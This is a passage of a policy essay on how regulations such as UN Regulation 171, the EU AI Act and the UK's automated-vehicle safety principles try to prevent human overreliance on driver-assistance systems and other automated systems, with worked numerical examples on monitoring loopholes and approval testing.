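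The hospital delivery robot would reach this level if a nurse could press a button after it stopped and hear that a bed was blocking its path. Level 4 concerns what the system would do in a given situation. It could be more useful for calibrating trust, because a nurse could find out before an emergency that the robot won't move aside until somebody raises the alarm. But the standard doesn't prescribe a level for each kind of product, and nurses could misunderstand the explanations a robot provides.

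### Tracing a clause on overreliance to its test

Regulation 171 warns that the better a system is, the more likely drivers are to trust it to work every time, and so supervise it less. Paragraph 5.1.2 therefore requires manufacturers to adopt strategies to "avoid driver overreliance". Manufacturers demonstrate compliance by meeting the detailed rules on information, driver monitoring and warnings, which officials can check without measuring reliance itself.

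The car must monitor both the driver's hands and her eyes. Suppose she looks away at 75 mph and ignores every warning. These are the latest times at which the car must respond:

| Time since she looked away | What the car must do | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Tell her to look at the road | 168 m |
| 8 seconds | Repeat the warning more strongly, with sound or vibration | 268 m |
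| 13 seconds | Tell her to take control immediately | 436 m |
| 18 seconds | Begin bringing the car to a safe stop | 603 m |

A manufacturer can make the car react sooner. After the car has begun this last step more than once, the driver can't switch the system on again until she restarts the car.

To get approval, the manufacturer has to provide evidence that its monitoring and warnings are effective. Officials then check them in several scenarios on a test track or public road. For example, a tester might look down at her lap and time the warnings.

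This is a reasonable test of the warnings but a poor test of overreliance, because the tester knows that she is looking away and that a warning should follow. The regulation doesn't specify how many ordinary drivers to test or how many of them must react in time. A manufacturer could offer a study of ordinary drivers as evidence but isn't required to.

The wording of a rule also affects how officials check it. If a rule says the system "shall" do something, a system that fails a test breaks the rule. If it says the system "shall be designed to" do something, officials mainly examine the design, because tests can't cover the requirement fully. The rules about keeping drivers engaged and encouraging them to understand the system use "shall be designed to". If an assessment finds that a car doesn't meet such a rule, the manufacturer can still try to show why, and how the car is still free from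 unreasonable risk.

### Short glances and wandering minds

The NTSB found that a brief glance at the road reset the attention timer in Ford's system. Regulation 171 covers this problem but leaves much of the solution to the manufacturer. A driver counts as watching the road again once she has looked back for long enough, with a minimum of 0.2 seconds. If nothing else limited her, she could repeatedly look away for 4.8 seconds and glance back for 0.2 seconds, keeping her eyes off the road 96% of the time without triggering a warning.

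The regulation therefore requires a strategy for handling repeated short glances away, and suggests making the driver look back for longer. That may not be enough, because a driver who had to look back for two seconds could still spend 71% of the time looking away. A limit on the total time looking away, such as ten seconds in any thirty, would reduce this to 33%. The NTSB recommended that Ford add up short distractions in this way, but Regulation 171 doesn't set such a limit.

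A driver can also look at the road without paying attention to it. Regulation 171's drafters acknowledge that monitoring can't directly detect this. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, objects that the newer rules depend too heavily on a driver's gaze. According to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), these rules let a car begin manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation, and let the driver take her hands off the wheel on motorways but not elsewhere.

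Norway's representative had a similar worry when the UN working party discussed the draft. According to GlobalAutoRegs, he welcomed the better driver monitoring but thought the extra freedom might bring assistance too close to full automation. His concern is fair, since a car that overtakes by itself gives its driver more reason to think it can drive without her.

Checking a driver's gaze is still worthwhile, because she can hardly notice a stationary car ahead while looking at a navigation screen. But having her eyes on the road doesn't prove that she is supervising.

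### Do the warnings work?

Some evidence suggests that drivers learn to satisfy a monitor without supervising the car any better. In a 2024 IIHS study, 14 people new to Tesla's Autopilot drove with it for about a month. They usually responded to a first warning within seconds, often by nudging the steering wheel, and warnings escalated less often over time. But around the time of the warnings, the drivers also did more things unrelated to driving.

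The study was small and had no comparison group, so it can't show how attentive these drivers would have been without warnings. The car also measured their attention mainly by force on the steering wheel, a check that drivers can pass more easily than one that uses a camera to track their eyes. A study of cars that meet Regulation 171 might give better results.

In 2024, the IIHS rated the safeguards in 14 partly automated driving systems. It gave 11 of them its lowest rating, "poor", and rated none "good". The ratings assess how the safeguards are designed, not how many crashes they prevent.

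The Autopilot study also shows why counting only the most serious warnings can mislead. Suppose a group of drivers gets 100 first warnings in their first week and ignores 10 long enough to get a stronger one. In their fourth week they get 130 but ignore only 4 that long. Serious lapses have fallen by 60%, even though the drivers are triggering more first warnings. The yearly reports that Regulation 171 requires have this weakness, because manufacturers must count how often the car has to respond to an unavailable driver but not how often it warns a driver to look at the road.

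### Overreliance beyond the road

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. The person in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when something is wrong, disregard the output and stop the system. She must also be able to "remain aware" of possible automation bias.

Awareness may not be enough, and experiments more strongly support having people form their own view before they see the advice. A provider could build this step into its product under Article 14, but the Act doesn't require it. The provider might instead add an on-screen warning, which a doctor could soon learn to ignore.

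The Act is more specific about systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work. Separate checks matter because they can catch more errors. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 30% of false matches. If their errors are independent, only 9% of false matches get past both, but if the second person just follows the first, 30% still do.

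Article 14 doesn't protect against undertrust in the same way. A doctor who perfectly understands a diagnostic program but rejects all its advice doesn't break any rule in the article, even if taking the advice would be better for her patients.

EASA's 2025 proposals for AI in aviation cover systems that assist a person and systems that work with one as a team. They build on a 2024 concept paper, which listed overreliance among the risks applicants should prevent. The paper also recommended telling users when a system is operating outside the conditions it was designed for. This could help a pilot more than a general warning about automation bias, because it tells her when to doubt the system. But most of the work on trustworthiness concerns whether the system deserves trust, including the quality of its data and testing, so a pilot could still trust it too little or too much.

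### Evidence for officials

The new UN rules for automated driving rely mainly on evidence that officials can examine. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), manufacturers need a safety management system, a safety case, and tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads. They also have to monitor their vehicles after launch. The rules consist of a regulation for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals, and a global technical regulation that others, such as the United States, can use as a basis for national law. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) dates their adoption to 24 June.

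Officials still have to judge whether a safety case is good enough, and one authority might accept evidence that another would reject. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes draft guidance meant to help authorities in different countries apply the rules the same way.

Regulation 171 shows how much an approval can depend on the manufacturer's own evidence. Officials run each basic driving test at least twice. If one run fails, they repeat it once, and the car passes if two runs succeed. A car that stops for a stationary vehicle only 70% of the time would still pass that test 78% of the time, assuming the runs are independent. The manufacturer must also document that the car succeeds in at least 90% of such tests, so the more demanding part of the check depends on its own documents.

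One basic test closely resembles the San Antonio crash, in which a car ahead swerved out of the lane and revealed a stationary vehicle. The test car travels at 70 km/h, or about 43 mph, whereas the Ford was going about 75 mph. Officials must also test other speeds within the manufacturer's declared limits. These tests can show what the car does at those speeds, but the driver may still overestimate what it can do at higher ones.

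After launch, manufacturers must report serious crashes to the approval authority as soon as practical and send it information about the system's safety at least once a year. The original regulation doesn't require manufacturers to publish these reports, so the reports do little to inform drivers directly. ETSC complains that Europe has no central agency to monitor such crashes, unlike the United States, where manufacturers report to NHTSA. It wants an EU agency that can investigate crashes independently. Britain's Act requires the government to publish a yearly assessment of how the country's self-driving vehicles perform, which would give outsiders more information.

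### Public acceptance

The UN rules are meant to strengthen trust among governments, industry and the public by ensuring that vehicles meet strict safety standards, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). This depends on people noticing and believing the evidence that vehicles meet those standards. An official who has read a car's safety case has good grounds to trust the car, but most passengers will know only that someone approved it.

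People may also read too much into an approval. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, published by the motoring federation FIA, FIA's Stefano Ammirati calls the rules the start of an evolving framework and not a definitive validation of the technology. A passenger who took approval to mean that the car was safe in all conditions would be overtrusting it.

Britain is deciding how safe the public needs automated vehicles to be. Its Automated Vehicles Act requires safety principles that aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make roads safer overall. The draft principles appear in the UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper published on 17 June. The consultation closed on 9 September, according to the law firm CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*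 (2026).

A careful driver is safer than the average one. Suppose 5% of miles are driven by people who are drunk or distracted and crash ten times as often as everyone else. The average crash rate would then be 1.45 times that of careful drivers, so a car that matched careful drivers would crash 31% less than average. But participants in Liu, Yang and Xu's study tolerated self-driving vehicles as widely as human-driven ones only when the self-driving vehicles were four to five times as safe. A vehicle could therefore meet the British standard and still be less safe than many people would tolerate.

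The UK government considered requiring self-driving vehicles to meet a higher standard than careful and competent driving. It cites a DG Cities report that found this could significantly increase public support. It proposes to keep the lower standard because nobody has defined a measurable higher one, and because stricter national rules could delay vehicles that might save lives. Those are reasonable arguments about safety, but they aren't evidence that the public will accept vehicles held to the lower standard.

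In government research, people accepted the standard more readily when they understood that it required better-than-average driving, but many found its wording ambiguous. Explaining the standard would therefore help, provided that the vehicles meet it. DG Cities found that messages about the vehicles' safety features worked better than messages about human error, but a persuasive message can raise trust just as easily when the vehicle is unsafe.

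None of the draft's ten principles directly concerns trust, but some could affect it. One requires vehicles to behave predictably and signal their intentions, which should help pedestrians judge what a vehicle will do. Another is meant to avoid a disproportionate increase in risk for any group, which partly addresses the worry that making passengers safer might put pedestrians at more risk.

The draft leaves out explainability, passengers' wellbeing and the moment when a vehicle hands control back to a person, because the government expects to deal with these elsewhere. Of these omissions, handovers matter most for overtrust. A person who trusts the car too much may be looking at her phone when she has to take over, whereas a passenger in a driverless taxi can seldom do anything about its mistakes.

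The government also rejected a numerical safety target because small early fleets wouldn't provide enough data to test it. Officials would instead judge how a vehicle behaves, such as how it responds to hazards. They assume that vehicles which behave like careful drivers will be as safe as careful drivers. That is plausible, but a vehicle can drive smoothly through a test and still pass a stopped school bus, so the assumption has to be tested by monitoring vehicles after launch.

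### Could a rule require calibrated trust?

The nearest thing to a requirement about users' trust comes from defence research. In 2023 the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University funded by the US Department of Defense, set up a centre with the department to measure and evaluate calibrated trust. The new centre's methods are guidance, not law.

Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's rule on autonomous weapons, was last revised in January 2023. It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires that they have training and an interface they can understand. An operator with all of these could still rely on the weapon too much.

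Regulators have practical reasons to prescribe specific steps for manufacturers. They can hold a manufacturer responsible for when a warning appears, but not for everything that affects drivers' trust. A manufacturer can also show before launch that a warning works, whereas overreliance may take months to develop.

Regulators could still check more often whether the steps have worked. Regulation 171 could require manufacturers to report how many times per hour their cars warn drivers to look at the road, separately for new and experienced users. If the same drivers got two warnings an hour in their first month and three an hour a year later, with the same software on similar roads, they would probably be looking away more. Regulators would also need to check the cameras that monitor drivers, since a manufacturer could lower the figure by making them less sensitive.
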